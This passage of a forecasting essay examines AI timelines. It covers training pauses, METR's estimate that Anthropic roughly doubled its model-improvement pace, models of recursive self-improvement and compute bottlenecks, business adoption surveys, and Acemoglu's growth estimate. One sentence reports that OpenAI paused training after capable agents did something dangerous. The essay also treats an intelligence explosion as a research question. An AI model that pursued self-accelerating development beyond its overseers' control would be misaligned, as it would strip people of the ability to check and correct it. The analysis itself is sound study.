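where F is the forecast at maximum speed, q is the chance of a serious pause before T, and d is how long it would delay the event. Suppose F gives 30% by the end of 2027 and 50% by the end of 2028. With a 40% chance of a one-year delay, the probability for 2028 falls from 50% to 42%.

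A pause is probably more likely if progress is fast. OpenAI stopped training because capable agents had done something dangerous, and faster progress would give companies and governments more reasons to stop. Allowing for pauses should therefore lower the probability of very early dates more than that of later ones.

The pauses of 2026 don't by themselves justify forecasting a long delay. By November 17, seven weeks after the report about GPT-6.1 Astra, Epoch AI had published tests of that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Rivals can keep working while one company waits, and a company that keeps buying chips during a pause can restart with more compute than it had. A canceled release also delays public use of a model more than it delays research inside the company, though OpenAI's September pause also covered internal use.

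Pauses also make Ord's prediction harder to test. The Epoch index includes only models with published scores, so a flat stretch in 2027 could mean that inputs had run short or that companies were withholding their best models. Costs would help distinguish the two. If compute were the limit, the price of each further gain should rise steeply before progress slowed, whereas a deliberate pause could come while gains were still cheap.

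## Whether AI can speed up its own development

If AI companies run short of chips and money, they could still improve their models by getting more out of the compute they have. AI already does some of the research this requires. Optimists expect this feedback loop to take progress far beyond what people could manage alone. Most skeptics who follow the field accept that AI helps but doubt that the help can keep growing, because new ideas get harder to find and researchers need compute to test them.

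Until November 2026, the evidence came mainly from AI companies describing their own work. Then METR, after eleven weeks at Anthropic, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Doubling the pace brings many milestones forward whatever the cause, but whether the speedup will grow into an intelligence explosion depends heavily on what caused it.

### The loop and its threshold

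Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three steps: better models supply more research labor, more labor produces more research output, and more output produces better models. He adjusts labor for quality, so a model that makes one researcher as productive as three counts as two additional researchers.

Davidson then asks whether the loop would accelerate if compute stayed fixed. Without that condition, a company that was just buying more chips could seem to have AI that sustains its own improvement.

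A simple model gives the condition. Efficiency here means how much ability a company gets from a given amount of compute. Each time efficiency doubles,

- research labor grows by a factor of 2^m,
- research output therefore grows by a factor of 2^(a × m), where a measures how much extra labor helps,
- the next doubling needs 2^b times as much research as the last, because the easiest ideas have gone.

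The next doubling then takes 2^(b − a × m) times as long as the last one. Progress accelerates only if

a × m > b.

If AI gave no help, m would be zero and each doubling would take longer than the one before. Companies can avoid that slowdown by hiring people and buying compute, but the model omits both by design.

The table sets a at 0.55 and b at 1, and assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months. These numbers are illustrative, not measured.

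| Growth in labor per doubling of efficiency | Growth in research output | Time for the second doubling | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 16 months | 10.3 years |
| 3 times | 1.8 times | 13 months | 6.0 years |
| 4 times | 2.1 times | 11 months | 4.4 years |
| 6 times | 2.7 times | 9 months | 3.0 years |

The threshold for a self-sustaining loop is about 3.5 times. Five doublings would take five years at a steady pace, and a loop slightly above the threshold would shorten that by only seven or eight months. Forecasters often argue about whether the loop can sustain itself, but to forecast a date, they also need to know how far above the threshold it is.

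Naam estimated in September that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If he is right, and his measure of strength corresponds to the ratio of a × m to b, each doubling would take about 1.7 to 1.9 times as long as the last unless companies added people or compute.

Estimates of how much AI can speed up its own development depend on how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates of past software progress by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that much of that progress came from better data rather than new algorithms.

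A feedback loop too weak to keep accelerating progress could still matter a lot. Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even without further acceleration, and he doubts that society could handle a speedup of that size.

### Experiments need compute

Researchers usually have to train or run models to find out whether an idea works. If a company gets ten times as many researchers and no more chips, many of them may have to wait for compute. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* lists this dependence on compute and the growing difficulty of finding new algorithms as main reasons some experts expect AI to speed up progress without setting off an intelligence explosion. Ege Erdil made a similar case in 2025, well before METR's report.

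How much this matters depends on how easily labor can replace compute. In one common formula,

research output = L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L is labor and C is compute, both as multiples of today's amounts. The elasticity of substitution in this formula is 1, so extra labor always helps, though less and less. To double research output through labor alone, a company needs about 3.5 times as much of it.

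An elasticity of 0.5 with the same weights gives a different formula:

research output = 1 / (0.55/L + 0.45/C).

Now extra labor can remove only the first term, so if compute stays at 1, even unlimited labor can't raise output above 1/0.45, or about 2.2 times today's.

| Research labor | Output, elasticity of 1 | Output, elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |
| 3.5 times | 2.0 times | 1.6 times |
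| 12 times | 3.9 times | 2.0 times |
| 100 times | 12.6 times | 2.2 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.2 times |

The weights are again only illustrative. The formulas give similar results for small increases in labor, so a company might not notice a ceiling until it had almost reached it. But the ceiling rises in proportion to compute, so a company that doubled its compute for experiments would raise it from 2.2 to 4.4. In practice, this kind of bottleneck would tie the pace of research to the pace of chip purchases.

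Unlike human researchers, AI agents that do research need chips to run, so a company with thousands of agents has to divide its chips between them and the experiments they propose. An estimate of how much labor AI could supply is therefore too high if it assumes that all the chips could run agents.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further and models the growth of time horizons as proportional to the growth of compute. Under OpenAI's own compute projections, the model predicts that AI will reach month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The paper describes its experimental evidence as limited. Its model also fits poorly with METR's findings at Anthropic, where progress sped up without faster growth in training compute.

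AI research also depends on compute in another way that may be harder to avoid, because some algorithms bring a large gain only in very big training runs. Epoch AI thinks a handful of these algorithms may account for much of the measured progress in efficiency. If so, a company with fixed compute would find few of these gains, however many researchers it had.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people work on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

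The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny reports that, by this measure, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR used all its evidence to estimate that the overall rate had about doubled, and said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

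The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses gave METR estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, which would exaggerate the later speedup, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

The higher estimate also depends on models that outsiders cannot test. The public Epoch index showed no such doubling. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), thezvi concedes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos, a model from early 2026, and otherwise no change in pace. But METR also had scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three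 that finished training between July and October. Anthropic had put the speedup at 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, a small model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said its own figure was higher because of the newer models.

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public version. According to METR, Anthropic said this was to protect information that could speed up other developers. Even the METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to interpret the redacted evidence, much of which had several plausible readings. Readers therefore have to rely more on METR's judgment than on its published data.

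There are reasons to give that judgment some weight. thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial speedup. METR had also been willing to criticize Anthropic. Its May review (METR, 2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

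Anthropic's public estimates were lower than METR's. In an August report, it wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, thought this more likely to be too high than too low, and called a speedup above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of its indicators and concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it put the speedup at 1.5 or more and still found no sustained doubling.

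These estimates are closer than the claims based on them. A company that measures a speedup of 1.7 can say it hasn't doubled its pace, and an evaluator who measures 1.9 can say it has, even though their intervals largely overlap. The difference matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed.

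The sequence also counts against the common suspicion that companies exaggerate how fast they are moving to impress investors. Anthropic published lower numbers than the outside evaluator did, even though it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this figure very uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If progress is now twice as fast, an 80% share would mean that AI sped it up by a factor of about 1.8. Using the estimate of 1.4 for all developers, the factor would be only 1.3.

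Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. In informal Slack polls, those using its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, employees using Claude Mythos 5 had reported half that gain. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person's productivity differs from a company's pace. In its May review, METR had already warned that its earlier research showed how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

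It is unclear what "12 times as productive" means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* spells out one meaning of an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. AI would have to be as useful as letting every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood considered a gain of that kind very unlikely.

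Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), writing for himself and noting that others at METR disagree, infers that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of an Anthropic researcher. With an elasticity of 1, doubling labor would make research about 1.5 times faster. But Kwa's inference assumes that a line of code is worth as much, and does as much, as it did before 2025. If AI writes three lines where a person would have written one, the gain is much smaller.

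Faster coding may also do little to speed up AI research as a whole. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before METR's report, estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times faster but AI progress only about 1.15 times faster. If the same relation held for larger gains, engineering would need to be about ten times faster to double the pace of progress.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how work is divided between people and AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes its scale, from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. In August, Claude did 26% of the work at AL4, up from under 1% in February. At that level, it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. It did none of the work at AL5. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, adds that Claude collaborated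 with staff on about 90% of their work.

The 26% can't explain a doubling by itself. If AI did that share of the work entirely on its own and changed nothing else, people could do at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much. Most of any larger gain would have to come from work that people and AI do together. Anthropic's staff likewise described AI to METR as more an assistant than an independent researcher. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they were given.

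Several critics think METR gives AI too much credit. Tadepalli argues that counting the growth of research compute brings AI's share of the speedup below half. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but experiments use compute too. In the formula with an elasticity of 1, having about 2.5 times as much research compute as the earlier trend implied would make research 1.5 times as fast without any help from AI, which is half of the increase needed to double its speed.

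The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano make a broader version of this argument. According to Naam, they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, and they leave open how much came from AI. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, which is easier than moving the frontier. OpenAI found a much smaller speedup in its own models, which supports his view. So far only Anthropic has reported a speedup this large, though an optimist could reply that it has better internal models or makes better use of them.

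The contributions of money and AI are hard to separate, however, because better models bring in the revenue that pays for staff and chips. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate when he wrote in 2026. Some of the extra inputs may therefore be an indirect effect of AI. But a feedback loop that depends on sales and chip production can't run as fast as one that needs only software, and it stops if customers stop buying or lenders stop lending.

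Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, by the economist Robin Hanson, lists others' further explanations for the doubling. It may be a one-time jump, it may come from benchmarks that no longer measure well, or Anthropic may have moved more of its training compute into reinforcement learning. METR's finding about training compute doesn't obviously rule out the last explanation, because a company can change how it divides its compute without increasing the total any faster. If that was the cause, Ord's argument about reinforcement learning would apply, and the speedup should fade as the easy gains run out. METR did see how Anthropic divided its training compute, but the public can't check METR's conclusion.

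AI probably caused a good part of the speedup at Anthropic, since people who had expected less changed their minds after seeing the internal data. The 80% figure is much less certain. The published evidence is consistent with estimates of AI's contribution anywhere from 1.2 to 1.8 times.

### Which bottlenecks survive

Davidson thinks METR's report rules out the skeptical view that compute is a strong bottleneck, so that faster growth in labor does almost nothing unless compute also grows faster. He argues that only labor growth had sped up at Anthropic, but progress still roughly doubled.

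Under the formulas, with an elasticity of 0.2 and the same weights as before, unlimited labor would raise output by a factor of only about 1.2. That limit can't be right if AI has already raised the pace by a factor of 1.8, and it looks doubtful even if the factor is 1.3. But Imas and Garicano's finding weakens this conclusion, because Davidson's argument only works if the extra speed came from labor.

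An elasticity of 0.5 remains possible even if AI caused the whole doubling. In that case, Anthropic would be close to the ceiling of 2.2 and could gain little more from AI labor until it had more compute. Davidson agrees that bottlenecks that take effect later were always the most plausible.

Knowing the size of the labor increase would help to distinguish these cases. If Anthropic's effective research labor has risen about 3.5-fold, a doubling of output fits an elasticity of 1, with no sign of a ceiling. If it has risen 12-fold, an elasticity of 1 predicts that research should be nearly four times faster, and the observed doubling instead fits an elasticity of 0.5. So the more literally someone takes what employees said in polls about their productivity, the stronger the evidence for a bottleneck.

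METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This is some evidence against an imminent ceiling, but METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and lacked confidence in its final view. Anthropic redacted the underlying analysis.

Davidson also revised his views on the other two steps of the loop. He now thinks better models increase research labor much more than he had believed, since a moderate rise in the index went with a large rise in labor. He only slightly raised his estimate of how much research output improves models. He argues that anyone who doubts AI's role should raise that last estimate further, because something must have sped up progress. That doesn't follow if the company's spending on people and research compute also grew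 faster, because progress could then double even with the loop as weak as skeptics already thought.

His overall conclusion is more cautious than the AI Futures Project's. He updated strongly toward AI research being fully automated soon, but only moderately toward an explosion afterwards, which he thinks "could go either way". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had been similarly careful in June, calling full recursive self-improvement "not inevitable" while warning that it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

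### What it does to a forecast

In April 2026, METR's researchers thought an intelligence explosion was unlikely to start that year, putting the chance at between less than 1% and about 10%, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026).

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), an earlier pilot study, asked about a threefold acceleration by 2029 in the growth of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The study then asked them to suppose that tests showed AI doing better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' only to 20.5%. Both groups still thought a threefold acceleration was unlikely, so they must have expected something other than AI's ability to hold research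 back.

A twofold speedup in one company's benchmark scores is a different event, so it doesn't show that either group was wrong. It does justify earlier dates for milestones that depend on well-specified work. Suppose a milestone is 30 points above today's best model on an index that had been rising by 15 points a year. The index would reach it in 24 months at the old rate, 17 months at 1.4 times that rate, and about 13 months at 1.9 times.

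That calculation treats the speedup as a single permanent change. If the loop is above its threshold, the pace will keep rising and the milestone will arrive sooner. If the speedup came from a one-time gain or from unsustainable spending, the pace will fall back. thezvi cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year. The extrapolation is based on a measure that had risen from under 1% to 26% in six months. Companies tend to automate the easiest tasks early, so the last part of the work may take much longer than the first.

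Another year of scores may not settle the question. METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the index could easily fail to distinguish a steady pace of twice the old rate from one that had risen to two and a half times. A company could learn more by giving similar research teams the same AI models but different amounts of compute, then comparing how much each team improved a model. If teams with few chips fell far behind despite plenty of AI help, compute would be the bottleneck.

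Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speedup would help other companies go faster. In his November 5 statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks". Separate figures for research labor and research compute would let outsiders estimate how well one replaces the other. They would be far more useful than another estimate of the total speedup, which would add little to METR's.

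## How fast firms and workers take up AI

Hospitals, insurers and law firms won't necessarily start using Anthropic's models any sooner, even if the company is now improving them twice as fast as before. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that economic effects would arrive slowly even if AI methods could improve arbitrarily fast, because most of the delay comes after a method exists. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity, to which they compare AI.

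### Four stages and their speed limits

In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the path from an idea to its economic effects into four stages.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials with professional users | Reliability and the last details of a product |
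| Early use | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Economic statistics | Changes to organizations, laws and norms |

The second and third stages depend on each other, since developers find out what is wrong with a product by watching people use it. That can be quick when failure is harmless, as when DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars improved through a similar loop, but it took more than twenty years because developers couldn't put many more cars on the road until the cars were safer. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many industries, and even individual firms, to need their own version of this loop, because much of the knowledge in an organization isn't written down.

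In the fourth stage, people have to coordinate their changes. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks. They also find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that weren't bottlenecks, because earlier software had already made them fast. In law and science, competition can absorb the gains. For example, if both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as many documents, the case may not end any sooner.

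### Where mistakes do serious harm

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly in high-stakes work. They collected about 50 cases in which organizations make decisions using predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used simple statistical methods that are decades old. Complex models are harder to test because nobody can anticipate all the conditions in which they will be used.

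Their main example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made by the medical software company Epic. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so the tool was credited with predicting cases that doctors had already identified.

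Surveys of whole industries can't test this part of the argument. In early October 2026, 27.6% of American health care and social assistance businesses were using AI, compared with 24.6% of all businesses, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. But a clinic that uses AI only to transcribe dictated notes counts the same as one that lets AI make diagnoses. In American Medical Association surveys, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to only 12% in 2024. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor, although both figures are too old to be much evidence about doctors now.

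### Why one model should not change the forecast

Interest in *AI as Normal Technology* surged after GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor thought these new readers had misunderstood them. They don't expect AI's abilities to stop improving, so how weak or impressive a new model is isn't evidence for or against their forecast. They care about how much people use the abilities that already exist. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using one on any given day.

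That example only partly supports the skeptics. GPT-5 switched to reasoning automatically when a question needed it, and use of reasoning rose dramatically. One product update largely removed a year's delay because users didn't have to learn anything. Delays of this kind are much easier to remove than those caused by laws or a company's structure.

Ignoring individual releases also makes the forecast harder to disprove, but the authors allow one exception. In a footnote to their guide, they wrote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is such a discontinuity. He added that no lab milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

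Recursive self-improvement has become more prominent in their work since 2025, when they barely discussed it. On November 10, 2026, five days after METR's report on Anthropic, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a nonprofit called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They put measuring progress toward recursive self-improvement first among their research questions. They still expect human and organizational change to limit the pace of social transformation more than AI's abilities do.

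They also want to remove some of the limits they describe. For instance, clinical trials may delay new drugs however fast AI discovers them, so they ask whether regulators could speed up testing. Their forecast of slow diffusion is therefore partly a forecast about policy, and it would become less accurate if governments took their advice.

### Electric motors in factories

The usual precedent for slow adoption is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison's companies opened their first central power stations in the early 1880s. In 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took roughly another two decades to reach half. Large productivity gains came in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first stations opened.

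Electricity was of limited use in a factory designed for steam. One large engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them. At first, many owners used an electric motor to turn the same shafts, which saved some power but didn't change how the work was done. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-story buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But few owners wanted to abandon a factory that was still in good condition, so much of the change came only when new factories were built.

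An office that uses AI to write the same reports for the same meetings is like a factory that used an electric motor to turn its old shafts. The comparison makes a long delay between adoption and productivity gains plausible, but it is a poor guide to the delay's length. Part of the 40-year delay with electricity was spent building power lines and making electricity cheaper, whereas a firm with computers and an internet connection can start using a new model the day it is released. Narayanan and Kapoor think this easier access has sped up diffusion only slightly, because access was never the main obstacle.

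### What the surveys count

The U.S. Census Bureau publishes the most regular measure of AI adoption by businesses. It sends a questionnaire to 200,000 businesses every two weeks and surveys each business again every twelve weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The questionnaire asks whether the business used AI "in any of its business functions" in the last two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Growth sped up, from 2.5 percentage points in the first 20 weeks to 4.8 in the next 26.

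Figures from before November 2025 aren't comparable with later ones, because the bureau then asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". According to TechInformed, the broader question almost doubled the reported share. In October 2026 an executive order made the bureau change the wording again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI". The share was 24.2% in the first survey with the new name and 25.0% in the second, so the name seems to have had little effect.

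Large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI. In September 2025, a chart from the investment firm Apollo appeared to show adoption starting to fall among firms with at least 250 employees. Their adoption rate has since risen, from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October on the new survey question. Adoption varies just as much by industry. In spring 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of firms using AI at 39.7% in the information industry and about 14% in retail.

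Other surveys report far higher adoption. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Goldman Sachs surveyed alumni of its training program for small businesses (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). People who apply for a business course are probably keener than average to try new tools, and Goldman Sachs doesn't claim that its survey represents all small firms.

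| Source of the figure | Who answered | What counts as adoption | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, early October 2026 | US businesses with employees | AI in any function in the last two weeks | 24.6% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries | The firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | 2,473 alumni of its program | The business uses AI | 86% |
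| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | The same alumni | AI fully integrated into core operations | 15% |

The last two rows come from the same people, so they differ only because they define adoption differently. Most adoption is still light. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that between November 2025 and January 2026, 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of AI. But the headline figure misses some use. Workers were using AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, more than the 18% that reported using it in a business function, because some employees start before their employer formally adopts it.

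Yotzov and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of executives used AI regularly, but use averaged only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. They did expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. In August 2026, McKinsey found that 37% of firms reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as a year earlier, even though the share of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue that were scaling up AI agents had risen from 27% to 40%.

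### Comparing the speeds

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the odds of adoption grow by a constant factor each year. The Census figures imply a factor of about 1.65 for AI. If that rate continues, 50% of American businesses will use AI by the end of 2028 and 90% by 2033. Electric motors went from 5% to 50% in twenty years, which implies a factor of about 1.16. The odds of using AI are therefore doubling about every 16 months, compared with a little under five years for electric motors.

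This comparison understates how fast electricity spread relative to AI. The figures for motors measure the share of work they did, whereas a business counts as using AI if one employee used it once in two weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about a claim that Americans took up generative AI faster than personal computers. In August 2024, 40% of adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Trying a computer also cost far more than trying generative AI.

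Measured by hours of use, AI may not be far ahead of where electric motors were in 1899. An executive who uses AI for 1.5 hours in a 40-hour week uses it for about 4% of working time, while motors supplied less than 5% of factory power in 1899. But hours of use will become a worse measure as agents improve. A person can start an agent in a minute and leave it to work all afternoon, so the time people spend with AI could fall while AI does more of the work.

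Businesses have learned to predict their own AI adoption fairly well, at least six months ahead. TechInformed reports that in late 2023 businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by only 14%. Later, adoption beat their expectations. By the first half of 2025, their plans were about right, according to a Federal Reserve (2026) note. In the surveys through early May 2026, at most 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and the actual share passed that in August. Because actual use is slightly ahead of plans, there is some evidence against the idea that firms announce AI projects but don't carry them out, though this doesn't show that the projects are large.

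### More code, slightly more software

Software should show large effects first, because programmers adopted AI early and it is very good at their work. A study of 802 developers by He and colleagues found pull requests (proposed code changes) at 2.09 times their baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had increased coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Downloads hadn't risen to match, so some of the extra releases may have had little value.

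Narayanan has an explanation for the difference, which he gave Yascha Mounk in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*. He divides most cognitive work into deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering the result, with roughly a third of the effort in each. In software, AI has mostly sped up the middle third. People still choose the problem, check the code, fit it into the customer's systems and take responsibility for it. If AI speeds up only the coding, by a factor of s, then

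output = 1 / (2/3 + 1/(3s)).

Doubling coding speed multiplies output by 1.2. Multiplying speed by 2.8, to match the 180% increase in coding activity, multiplies output by about 1.27, which is close to the 30% increase in releases. The match proves little, because coding activity is not the same as coding speed and the thirds are a rough guess. But under this formula, even instant coding could raise output by only 50%.

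Mounk asked why AI couldn't learn to do the other two-thirds within three, five or ten years. We can't tell from the evidence so far, because it comes from agents used mainly for coding. If teams of the same size shipped well over 1.5 times as many releases as before, and the releases were no smaller or worse, that would suggest AI was shortening the other two-thirds too.

### Users and revenue

Optimists often cite the growth of ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor say the chart that made this growth famous is misleading because it compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until one's friends join, and with Netflix, which required a subscription. Two months is also too short for people to change how they work. They add that ChatGPT had apparently only doubled to 200 million users a year later. Growth then sped up, and in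 October 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman said that more than 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week. No outsider has audited that figure, and it counts someone who asks one question a week the same as someone who uses ChatGPT all day.

Revenue is better evidence of serious use because customers have to decide AI is worth paying for. OpenAI's chief financial officer said the company's annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. In late September 2026, Axios reported from unnamed sources that it was near $70 billion. A source told Reuters that Anthropic's was above $65 billion at the end of July. All three figures are unaudited, and annualized revenue is usually a recent month's sales multiplied by 12, so it can differ a lot from what a company earns in a year. Anthropic will have to publish audited accounts if it sells shares to the public as planned.

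If these figures are roughly right, spending on AI is growing much faster than the number of firms that use it, so existing customers must be paying more or the new ones must be unusually large. That is hard to reconcile with the view that most adoption is superficial. But the two companies' revenue is still only about 0.1% of world output, and a fast-growing share of customers' spending may go to a few heavy uses such as coding. Firms' spending on AI can also rise for some time before their own output does.

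### Whether AI can install itself

AI might help firms redesign their offices around it, whereas electric motors couldn't help redesign factories. An agent could read a company's old software, connect it to new tools, write the training material and test the result. Much of what slows adoption is cognitive work like this, so if AI becomes good at it, the delays in the third and fourth stages would shrink as models improve. This is the most important objection to reasoning from electrification, because it challenges the assumption that better methods leave the speed limits on later stages unchanged.

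So far, AI companies still need people to install their products. OpenAI's "forward deployed engineers" work at customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and even directly with farmers. Agents also can't read knowledge that nobody wrote down, and managers still have to decide who gives up a budget or takes the blame for a mistake. A good test would be to track how many engineer hours it takes to get a customer of a given size from a signed contract to routine use. A sharp drop with each new model would mean that AI was doing its own installation, while a flat number despite better models would strongly support Narayanan and Kapoor.

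Alternatively, old firms may never reorganize, and new ones may replace them. Mounk suggested that companies designed around AI from the start could let it make judgments that existing companies reserve for people. Narayanan called this a key point of disagreement with critics who share his view of the timescale but expect a larger transformation. Yotzov and colleagues found higher AI use at younger firms, which is slight evidence for this possibility, though young firms may simply be quicker to adopt any software.

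Even if firms built around AI replace older firms quickly, the process can take years. If the AI firms start with 1% of the sales in a market, and the ratio of their sales to those of older firms doubles every year, they would reach half the market in a little under seven years. If the ratio grew by 50% a year, they would need about eleven. Industries that require licenses, such as medicine and banking, would probably take longer. A forecaster can track the market share of firms founded since 2023 and their sales per employee. A few tiny companies with huge revenues would be weak evidence of replacement, since software has produced those before. It would be much stronger evidence if ordinary businesses, such as accountants or insurance brokers, were losing customers to much smaller rivals.

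## How much economic growth AI can produce

Even if every firm used AI, output would barely rise if AI did only a small share of the work, or made that work only slightly cheaper. Daron Acemoglu estimates both effects in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a 2024 working paper that he published in a journal in 2025. His forecast multiplies three numbers:

gain in total factor productivity = share of tasks AI can affect × share of those worth automating within ten years × average cost saving.

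A version of Hulten's theorem holds that when a task gets slightly cheaper, economy-wide productivity rises by the percentage saving times the task's share of total costs.

### Acemoglu's three numbers

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists the inputs to Acemoglu's estimate of how much AI will add to growth. Acemoglu assumes that AI can affect about 20% of tasks in the US economy and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Automation saves 27% of labor costs on average, but labor is only about half the cost of a task, so the total saving per task is about 14%. Across 4.6% of tasks, that produces a gain of 0.66% over ten years (0.71% in the 2024 version), or about 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the early experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn.

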